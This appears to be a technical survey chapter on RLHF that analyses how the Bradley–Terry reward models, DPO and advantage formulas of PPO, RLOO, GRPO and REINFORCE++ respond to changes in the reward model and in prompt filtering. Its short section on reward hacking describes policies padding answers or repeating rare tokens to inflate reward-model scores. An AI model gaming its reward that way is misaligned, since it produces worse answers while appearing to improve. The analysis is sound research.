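# Sensitivity of RLHF methods to the reward model and to prompt preprocessing

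## How RLHF works and what it means to change the reward model or the prompts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness or tone, which nobody can put into a formula but people recognise when they compare two answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those comparisons and gives each answer a score. Developers then adjust the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, so that its answers score higher.

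ChatGPT made RLHF widely known. RLHF is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised November 2026) divides training after pretraining into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program such as a maths checker or a set of unit tests computes the score. RLHF and RLVR share many algorithms, so much of the recent evidence about those algorithms comes from verifiable rewards and may not apply to learned rewards.

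A developer who runs RLHF has to supply a reward model and a set of prompts as well as the language model. Developers often choose an algorithm based on experiments that used someone else's reward model and prompts, so it matters in practice how much the results depend on each.

### The three steps

The standard RLHF recipe goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and the model learned to imitate them. In the second step, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model learned from the pairs which answer people preferred. In the third step, the model being trained,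 called the policy, answered 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored these answers, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the policy towards those that scored well.

The second step uses a preference dataset to fit the reward model, and the third uses a prompt dataset to train the policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) lists these as separate inputs. A developer can therefore filter the prompt dataset without changing the preference dataset, and from here on "changing the prompts" refers to doing so.

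### What the preference data leave undetermined

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training picks the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

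$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller chose, $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$ the preference dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. The loss falls as the chosen answer pulls ahead of the rejected one.

Only the gap between two answers to the same prompt enters this formula. Take any function $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone and add it to every score. The gap becomes

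$$\big[r_\phi(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r_\phi(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

and the loss does not move. Suppose a reward model gives two poems the scores 2 and 1, and two answers to a tax question the scores −5 and −6. It fits the data exactly as well as a model that scores both pairs 2 and 1. Nothing in the preference data supports the conclusion that the poems were better than the tax advice. A reward model is, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has it, "not an absolute measurement device".

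Ouyang and colleagues knew that adding a constant to the scores didn't change their loss, so before the reinforcement learning step they shifted all scores by one number to make the contractors' own answers average zero. This sets a single offset for the whole model but doesn't change the offsets between prompts. Zeng and colleagues point out that determining those would require a known reward for some reference answer. Similar prompts probably get similar offsets, because a neural network generalises across prompts. But *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are meaningfully comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect. If labellers compared poems only with other poems, the offset between poems and tax questions is an arbitrary result of training.

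Reward scores can be compared safely within a prompt, but comparing them across prompts is risky. Some training algorithms compare across prompts when they average rewards over a whole batch, and so does anyone who filters prompts by score. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a filter that keeps low-scoring prompts. The paper reports that scores were distributed differently in different task domains, and it normalises them within each domain before selecting prompts. With such a filter, changing the reward model also changes the prompt set.

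### The objective and the KL penalty

In the third step the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers to prompts from the training set $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. This divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the policy favours answers that are improbable under the reference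 model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used the penalty in 2026.

This problem has an exact solution, at least for a policy that could take any form at all:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r_\phi(x,y)\Big)$$

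with $Z(x)$ a number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Much of what follows about sensitivity can be read off this line. If we add a constant $c(x)$ to the scores, the numerator and $Z(x)$ both grow by the factor $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$, which cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the general result: two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. They add a warning about the way there. A term of this kind leaves the optimum alone, but unless something subtracts it, the gradient can have high variance and learning can become unstable. Algorithms deal with it by subtracting a reference level, or baseline, from the reward, and they differ mainly in how they compute one.

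The scale of the scores affects the optimal policy. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two reward models can rank every answer identically and still produce different policies under the same settings.

In this idealised setting, the solution for each prompt does not depend on the other prompts, so deleting half of $\mathcal{D}$ would not change the best policy on the remaining half. But real policies share one set of parameters across all prompts, learn from a limited number of sampled answers, stop short of the optimum and are then used on questions from outside the training set. Prompt filtering therefore has its effects during training and in generalisation, which is why the evidence about it has to be largely experimental.

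### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving the answer. For example, if labellers tend to choose the longer of two answers, a reward model fitted to their choices will score longer answers higher, and a policy trained against it will learn to pad. Lambert's examples are wordy, confident-sounding answers and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to score well.

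Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured the effect in a 2022 experiment that Lambert describes. They split a preference dataset in two, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the reward models. After roughly 150,000 training samples, the policy's score kept rising on that reward model but not on the other. The test probably understates the problem, since a bias common to both halves, such as labellers' preference for longer responses, would raise both scores.

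Reward hacking is one reason to expect RLHF results to depend on the reward model. Each reward model has its own errors, and a strongly optimised policy learns to exploit the errors of the one it trains against.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

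$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is hopelessly expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry gap. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy itself. Let $h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ stand for how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model does, on a log scale. The loss is then

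$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Training runs on a fixed set of preference pairs. The policy writes no new answers, and no reward model scores anything while it learns.

DPO still depends on the choice of reward model or other judge, because someone or something has to label the preference pairs. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets now use a strong language model as the judge. Changing the judge changes which answers are marked as preferred, but these labels are fixed before training begins. DPO also has no separate prompt set, so filtering prompts removes their labelled pairs. Online variants sample new answers from the current policy and collect preferences on them during training, so the judge affects training as it runs.

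### What can differ between two reward models

Developers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model and adding a small output layer that produces one number. The choice of base model can affect how well the trained policy performs. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) evaluated over 100 reward models and trained policies against some of them with PPO. They found that a policy can be significantly worse when its reward model comes from a different model family than its own, even if that reward model does well on their benchmark.

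A larger reward model is not necessarily more accurate. In their results, a reward model with 8 billion parameters from the company Skywork averaged 84.1 out of 100, while one with 70 billion from another developer averaged 76.5. The two also differ in base model and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Reward models also differ in type. The ones described so far are scalar, meaning they take in text and output a number. A generative reward model is a language model that reads written instructions and judges the answers in words or grades. Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In RLVR, the scorer is a program with no learned preferences. Malik and colleagues ran the same tests on scalar models and generative judges, and the ranking changed with the subject. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5 overall,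 behind the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, but beat it on maths by 89.8 to 77.6.

The reward model's training data is also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth, accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% on the groups used for training. That is a small drop, but all the groups came from one pool of contractors with the same instructions. Noise also appears as differences in score between equally good answers. For example, "red" and "green" are both correct when someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, so any difference in their scores pushes the policy in a direction unrelated to quality.

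Finally, the scale of the reward scores can change by design or by accident. Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss to reflect how strongly labellers preferred the chosen answer; the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains. Multiplying all scores by $c$ also multiplies their variance by $c^2$, so in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) normalise scores in their experiments to avoid mistaking a difference in units for a real one. An experimenter who swaps one published reward model for another without controlling for such differences changes the base model, data, size, scale and noise at once, and cannot tell which of them changed the result.

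### Three operations that share the word "truncation"

Trimming the prompt set, usually called prompt filtering, means removing whole prompts before or during training because they are too easy, too hard, badly written or high-scoring. Ouyang and colleagues already used a mild form of it for InstructGPT. They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 from each user and removed those containing personal information.

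Truncating a long prompt keeps it in the set but removes the tokens beyond a length limit. A cut at the end may remove the question, and a cut at the start may remove the instructions or the document that the question is about. Truncation changes $x$ for the policy, and also for the reward model if it reads the same shortened text. Some developers instead filter out prompts that exceed the limit.

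An answer is cut off when the policy reaches its output limit before finishing. This changes $y$ and its score, since a scalar reward model often computes the score at the end-of-answer token, which a cut-off answer lacks. This is a training problem, but it is separate from prompt preprocessing, which here means trimming the prompt set or shortening individual prompts.

### Two senses of robustness

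People who call an algorithm robust to the reward model may mean that its final quality stays about the same when the reward model changes, or that the ranking of algorithms stays the same. Either can hold without the other. If algorithms P and Q reach win rates of 60% and 55% with one reward model and 50% and 45% with a second, the ranking holds but quality drops. If they instead go from 60% and 59% to 59% and 60%, quality stays about the same but the ranking flips. The first sense matters to a developer who has to use a mediocre reward model, and the second to one choosing an algorithm from published comparisons.

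Many experiments don't test the effect of changing either the reward model or the prompts. *REINFORCE++* (2025), for example, reports that reward rose more steadily with its method than with the GRPO algorithm in a general RLHF test, but both used the same fixed reward model.

Measuring sensitivity in either sense requires a measure of quality from outside the training run, such as human judgements or a benchmark. Training scores are not comparable across reward models, because two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way but differ in offset and scale. With a large enough $\beta$, any algorithm becomes insensitive to its reward model because the policy barely moves from its starting point. A claim of steady quality therefore means little without the size of the improvement over the starting model.

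## How each algorithm turns rewards into updates

The algorithms that train on the policy's own scored answers all build on one rule, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the trainer moves the policy's parameters along

$$A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the answer more probable. The advantage $A$ sets how far to move, and a negative advantage makes the answer less probable. In the simplest form of REINFORCE, the advantage is the score, so an answer that scores 0.1 still becomes more probable, but with a weaker update than one that scores 0.9. The other algorithms subtract a baseline, and some also divide by a measure of spread. Most of an algorithm's sensitivity to the reward model comes from these two steps.

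### What a baseline does

Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ leaves the average update alone, provided the baseline does not depend on the answer it is applied to. The reason is that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b(x)\sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Suppose a policy answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, its only parameter is the log-odds of "yes", and both answers have an advantage of 1. Each "yes" raises the parameter by 0.2 and each "no" lowers it by 0.8. Since "yes" is four times as common, these changes cancel on average.

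The constant of 1 does not cancel in any single draw, where it adds random movement with a standard deviation of 0.4. If "yes" deserves a score 0.02 higher than "no", the useful part of the update is 0.16 × 0.02 = 0.0032, and the trainer needs roughly 16,000 draws before the noise in the average shrinks to that size. For a gap of 0.8, it needs about ten. Leaving the constant in can therefore hide small score differences in a short run, though it does no harm in a long one.

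### Seven advantage formulas

Suppose the policy writes $G$ answers to a prompt, with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s_x$.

Plain REINFORCE uses the reward itself as the advantage, $A_i = r_i$. Practical versions subtract from the reward a baseline shared across all prompts. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes a baseline that is a moving average of past rewards, and Lambert's *Lecture 4* gives code that uses the mean of the current batch.

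PPO trains a second network, the critic, which reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. With $V_t$ for the prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ for the reward at that token, the advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the sum equals the actual remaining reward minus $V_t$, so the critic is only a baseline. Lower values replace part of the actual score with the critic's predictions. At the common setting of 0.95, a token 100 places before the end of an answer gets only 0.6% of the final score directly, and the rest comes from the critic. PPO then depends on how well the critic has learned this particular reward model. Ahmadian and colleagues tested several values on 7-billion-parameter Llama models with a learned reward, and found that reward was highest at $\lambda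 = 1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased.

ReMax scores one extra answer $\hat y$, which the policy writes by picking its most probable token at every step, and uses that score as the baseline:

$$A = r(x,y) - r(x,\hat y)$$

According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the name combines REINFORCE with the argmax that selects those tokens.

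RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each answer with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

The cancellation above holds exactly for ReMax and RLOO because neither baseline uses the score of the answer it is applied to. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) lists PPO and GRPO as methods that do not meet this condition.

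GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_x}$$

GRPO's group mean includes the answer's own score, but this has little effect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that $r_i - \bar r$ equals the RLOO advantage times $(G-1)/G$, a constant that the learning rate can absorb. GRPO therefore differs from RLOO mainly in dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

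REINFORCE++ uses statistics of the whole training batch $B$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}_B(R)}{\mathrm{std}_B(R)}$$

Here $R$ is the score with a KL penalty already inside it. By default the policy writes one answer to each prompt. A variant with a group baseline needs several. It subtracts the group mean from each score and then normalises the results over the batch:

$$A_i = \frac{(r_i-\bar r) - \mathrm{mean}_B(r-\bar r)}{\mathrm{std}_B(r-\bar r)}$$

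The *REINFORCE++* paper gives the example of 1,024 answers from 256 prompts.

A group mean from a handful of answers is noisy. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that this mean falls below the policy's true average about half the time. With graded rewards, an answer worse than the policy's average can then get a positive advantage because the other sampled answers happened to be even worse. RLOO, GRPO and the group-baseline variant all have this problem.

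Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does not need an advantage estimate. In the version called RAFT, the trainer samples several answers to each prompt and fine-tunes on the one with the highest reward, so only the ranking of answers to the same prompt matters.

### Where the KL penalty enters

Ahmadian and colleagues put the KL penalty inside the reward for REINFORCE and RLOO:

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

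PPO and REINFORCE++ subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token before computing advantages. GRPO and REINFORCE++ with a group baseline compute advantages from the raw scores and add the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term.

Where the penalty is applied matters when the scale of the scores changes. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 and two answers score 2 and 0. The first answer's log-probability is 10 higher under the policy than under the reference model, while the second's is the same under both. RLOO subtracts a penalty of 0.5 from the first answer's score, leaving 1.5 against 0, and makes that answer more probable. With a reward model that ranks answers identically but gives scores a tenth as large, the first answer gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and RLOO makes it less probable. Dividing both totals by a batch-wide standard deviation afterwards would not restore the sign. GRPO gives the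 two answers +1 and −1 under either reward model, and its penalty keeps the same weight relative to them.

With a KL penalty, the scale of the reward scores stops mattering only if the algorithm normalises them before adding the penalty. RLOO and ReMax don't normalise the scores, so their users have to retune $\beta$ when the scale changes, even if they add the penalty as a separate loss. Without a KL penalty, multiplying all scores by ten makes RLOO's gradients ten times larger. This would act like a tenfold learning rate, but the Adam optimiser largely cancels it by adjusting its steps to the typical size of recent gradients.

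*REINFORCE++* shows that the usual estimator of GRPO's separate penalty has the gradient of the divergence from the reference model to the policy, which is the opposite direction from the penalty in the RLHF objective. This estimator contains the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which can become very large when the policy makes an answer very rare. The group-baseline variant instead uses half the squared log-ratio, whose gradient matches that of the penalty in the RLHF objective.

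### Shifts, changes of scale and ties

The formulas determine how each method responds to four changes in the scores. "Noise" in the table means the average update stays the same but individual updates vary more.

| Method | Add a constant to every score | Multiply every score by $c>1$ | Add a constant to one prompt's scores | All answers to a prompt score alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | Noise | Weaker KL penalty | Noise | Pushes all of them by their score |
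| PPO | No effect once the critic adapts | Weaker KL penalty | No effect once the critic adapts | Pushes them by the critic's error |
| ReMax | No effect | Weaker KL penalty | No effect | Zero only if the extra answer ties too |
| RLOO | No effect | Weaker KL penalty | No effect | Zero |
| GRPO | No effect | No effect | No effect | Zero |
| REINFORCE++ | No effect | Weaker KL penalty | Noise | Pushes all of them by their distance from the batch mean |
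| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | No effect | No effect | No effect | Zero |

The fourth column matters most for plain REINFORCE++, because the offset between one prompt's scores and another's is arbitrary. ReMax, RLOO, GRPO and the group-baseline variant remove the offset by subtracting a score for the same prompt. PPO's critic takes the prompt as input and can learn the offset. Lambert notes that developers often initialise the critic from the reward model, which puts the critic's first predictions near the right level. If someone swaps the reward model but keeps the old critic, every answer to a prompt whose offset has changed gets a wrong advantage until the critic learns the new offset.

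Prompts whose answers all get the same score are called zero-variance prompts, and they matter a lot in training on checkable answers. If every answer scores 1, RLOO computes 1 − 1 = 0 for each. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so it computes 0/0, and Lambert lists the resulting invalid numbers among common silent bugs. His code adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation, which makes the result 0. With either algorithm, the reward then contributes nothing to the update. The KL penalty can still change the policy, because answers with equal scores may have drifted from the reference model by different amounts.

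For right-or-wrong rewards the frequency of ties follows from the policy's success rate $p$ on the prompt:

$$P(\text{all alike}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, a group of eight answers will all get the same score 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with solve rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B. With eight answers per prompt, 44% of prompts would give no reward signal. With 64 answers, 17% still would give none, partly because the model solved 11.2% of the problems either always or never.

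A learned reward model almost never gives two different answers exactly the same score, so ties are rare in RLHF. Near-ties occur instead, and RLOO and GRPO behave very differently when they do.

### A worked example

A batch might contain two prompts with four answers each. The answers to the easy prompt score 0.90, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.92, and the answers to the hard prompt score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, people would prefer the higher-scoring answer 50.5% of the time on the easy prompt, where the gap is 0.02, and 69% of the time on the hard prompt, where the gap is 0.8.

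The easy group has a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the hard group has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.346, and the whole batch has a mean of 0.605 and a standard deviation of 0.391. The table below gives the advantages without the KL penalty. The ReMax row assumes the extra answers scored 0.90 and 0.1. The PPO row assumes $\lambda = 1$, a critic that predicts each prompt's mean exactly, and no batch-wide normalisation.

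| Method | Easy, 0.90 | Easy, 0.92 | Hard, 0.1 | Hard, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | +0.90 | +0.92 | +0.10 | +0.90 |
| PPO | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| ReMax | 0 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.80 |
| RLOO | −0.013 | +0.013 | −0.27 | +0.80 |
| GRPO | −1 | +1 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | −0.04 | +0.04 | −0.82 | +2.45 |
| REINFORCE++ | +0.75 | +0.81 | −1.29 | +0.75 |

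The raw-score gap on the hard prompt is 40 times the gap on the easy one. RLOO and the group-baseline variant keep that ratio. Under GRPO the gap is 2.31 on the hard prompt and 2 on the easy one, so a difference that may be noise in the reward model counts almost as much as a clear success on a hard prompt. The constant of 0.0001 in Lambert's code barely changes this, since it would lower the advantages on the easy prompt only from 1 to 0.99.

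REINFORCE++ instead makes all four answers to the easy prompt more probable, because that prompt's scores are high. It also gives the ordinary answer to the easy prompt the same credit as the one good answer to the hard prompt.

Bradley–Terry training permits adding 1 to every easy answer's score. With this change, RLOO, GRPO and the group-baseline variant return the same values as above. ReMax does too, because the score of its extra answer also rises by 1. For REINFORCE++, the batch mean rises to 1.105 and the standard deviation to 0.841. The easy answers get about +0.94 and +0.97, the poor hard answers −1.19, and the good hard answer −0.24. REINFORCE++ now makes the only good answer to the hard prompt less probable, even though that answer's score has not changed.

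The good answer still has the highest advantage within the hard prompt. Only the amount shared by all four answers has changed, and by the argument about baselines, a shared amount averages out over repeated sampling. The cancellation is not quite exact because the batch mean and deviation include the answer's own score, but the bias is small because that score is only one of 1,024 in the batch.

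The noise is a more serious problem. The arbitrary offset enlarges the shared pushes and also inflates the batch deviation, which shrinks the useful contrast. The good answer to the hard prompt stood 2.05 above the poor ones before the shift and 0.95 above them after it. Bigger batches average out more of the noise, but they do not restore the contrast, because the batch deviation still reflects the offsets between prompts.

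### Is dividing by the per-prompt deviation biased?

All answers to a prompt share the same divisor, so dividing by it changes the prompt's weight relative to other prompts but not the direction of its reward update.

For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick worked out the weights. Let $\Delta$ be the average gradient direction of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the prompt's update is

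$$s_x^2\,\Delta \ \text{ without the division}, \qquad s_x\,\Delta \ \text{ with it}, \qquad s_x = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Prompts whose responses are evenly split between success and failure get the largest multiplier, whether or not the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With large groups, a prompt at 50% success gets 5.3 times the multiplier of a prompt at 5% without this division, and 2.3 times with it.

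RLOO's update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $p$, the success rate. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead. Its slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so one more percentage point of success raises this objective 2.3 times as much at 5% or 95% as at 50%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. The paper contrasts GRPO's per-prompt division with normalisation over a whole batch, which uses the same divisor for every prompt.

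Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, in the limit of large groups, the division raises the share of the total update that goes to prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. With eight answers per prompt, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0% in a simulation that started from the same difficulty distribution.

The extra weight is useful when the policy can learn something worthwhile from a rare success, and harmful when the success was luck. A single correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, while a correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) argues that some of this extra weight can go to answers that were rewarded without sound reasoning.

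The distortion can be far larger with learned rewards than with right-or-wrong scores. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a group of eight that is not unanimous has a deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so the divisor varies by a factor of at most about 1.5 between prompts that give any signal. Reward-model deviations have no such minimum. In the worked example the two deviations differ by a factor of 35, and the easy prompt's could have been smaller still. Experiments that find little effect from the division with checkable rewards may therefore be weak evidence about RLHF.

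The same division weakens the KL penalty unevenly. For one prompt, GRPO follows

$$\frac{1}{s_x}\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}$$

which points in the same direction as $\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta s_x\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}$. The effective penalty is $\beta s_x$, or 0.01β on the easy prompt and 0.35β on the hard one. So the policy is freest to drift from the reference model on exactly those prompts where the reward model sees the least difference between answers.

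The *REINFORCE++* paper gives a different proof of bias. It assumes that each score is a true baseline plus independent Gaussian noise $\epsilon_i$, which stands for the answer's true advantage, and shows that GRPO's average advantage for a given $\epsilon_i$ does not equal $\epsilon_i$. This test is too strict, because dividing by any constant other than 1, even a perfectly known deviation, would also fail it while changing only the step size. The stronger part of the proof is that the divisor depends on the answer itself. An exceptional answer raises the deviation and so reduces its own advantage. With three equal scores and one higher one, the highest gets an advantage of 1.73 whether it leads by 0.02 or by 20. With only two answers per prompt, GRPO always returns −1 and +1 unless they tie. By contrast, in a batch of 1,024 answers, one answer barely affects the deviation.

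Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the group mean makes hard prompts seem easier than they are if a trainer looks only at groups with mixed results. At a true success rate of 5% and eight answers per group, the mean in mixed groups averages about 15%. Advantages are then too low on average for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this error, and a similar one can arise with bounded continuous rewards. However, Yang and colleagues say that the group mean is unbiased over all groups, and the practical consequence is less clear than the title suggests. Groups in which every answer gets the same reward add nothing to a mean-centred update, whether or not the trainer discards them, so the total over all sampled groups is still RLOO's unbiased gradient, up to a constant factor. The error matters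 if a trainer treats these advantages as measurements of how good an answer was.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division is useful because it acts as an adaptive step size. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's objective is bounded by a multiple of its reward variance. When the variance is small, the objective is nearly straight, so the trainer can take larger steps without overshooting. They also prove a better convergence bound for GRPO than for plain REINFORCE when the average deviation over prompts and training steps is below 0.4. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question and prompts that do not interfere with each other. In their experiments on maths problems, per-prompt normalisation beat both batch-wide normalisation and no normalisation at 1.5 billion parameters, but the three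 were statistically indistinguishable at 7 billion.

Lambert adds that removing the division gives less weight to hard questions with a few correct answers, which may be the ones worth learning from. This is consistent with Bay and Yearick's simulation, in which the hardest quarter of prompts reached a success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one could not worsen performance on another, which can happen in a language model. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on the GSM8K maths problems. Removing both the division and GRPO's length normalisation gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The difference was about as large as the spread between runs.

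All this evidence for per-prompt normalisation comes from checkable rewards, where a small standard deviation means that the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. With a learned reward model, a small standard deviation may mean that the answers are equally good. Dividing by it then enlarges the step, and the policy learns the reward model's noise faster. The case against per-prompt normalisation is therefore considerably stronger for RLHF than for RLVR, though so far it is based only on the formulas.

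### What the formulas predict

If a new reward model ranks answers in the same order as the old one but spreads its scores more widely, PPO, ReMax, RLOO and REINFORCE++ should move the policy further from the reference model. Raising $\beta$ in proportion to the spread should undo this. The wider spread should have little effect on GRPO and the group-baseline variant.

If the rewards for each prompt shift by a different constant, plain REINFORCE++ should train more slowly, while methods with a per-prompt baseline should be unaffected. PPO should perform worse briefly, while its critic learns the new reward levels.

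GRPO should be the most vulnerable to a reward model that makes small errors among equally good answers, including consistent errors. If the easy answers that scored 0.92 were longer but no better, GRPO would push the policy toward longer answers almost as strongly as toward the solution to the hard prompt. Removing prompts whose scores barely differ should help GRPO a good deal and RLOO very little.

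Rare, extreme scores should reverse the order. If the reward model mistakenly gives the good answer to the hard prompt 9 instead of 0.9, its RLOO advantage jumps from 0.8 to 8.9, while its GRPO advantage stays at 1.73. Batch-wide normalisation limits the jump but shrinks the advantages of all the other answers in the batch.

Filtering out prompts whose answers all receive the same score should save GRPO and RLOO computing time and otherwise act mainly like a change in batch size, because those prompts give them no reward signal. In plain REINFORCE, the filter removes real updates. With rewards of +1 and −1, when every answer to a prompt is wrong, the update lowers the probability of all of them. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) attributes much of GRPO's lead over plain REINFORCE to GRPO's implicit removal of prompts with only wrong answers.

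Filtering can also change the advantages of answers to the remaining prompts. If the easy prompt is removed from the worked example, the advantage of the good answer to the hard prompt rises from +0.75 to +1.73 under REINFORCE++ but stays at +0.80 under RLOO. A larger batch does not reduce this effect if the filter removes the same fraction of prompts. Judging by the formulas, REINFORCE++ should depend more than RLOO on which other prompts are in the batch, which seems to conflict with the *REINFORCE++* paper's claim of robustness to the prompt set. The paper bases that claim on a different mechanism, arguing that per-prompt baselines lead the policy to overfit easy training prompts. An advantage formula alone cannot show whether they do.

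## Why an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly

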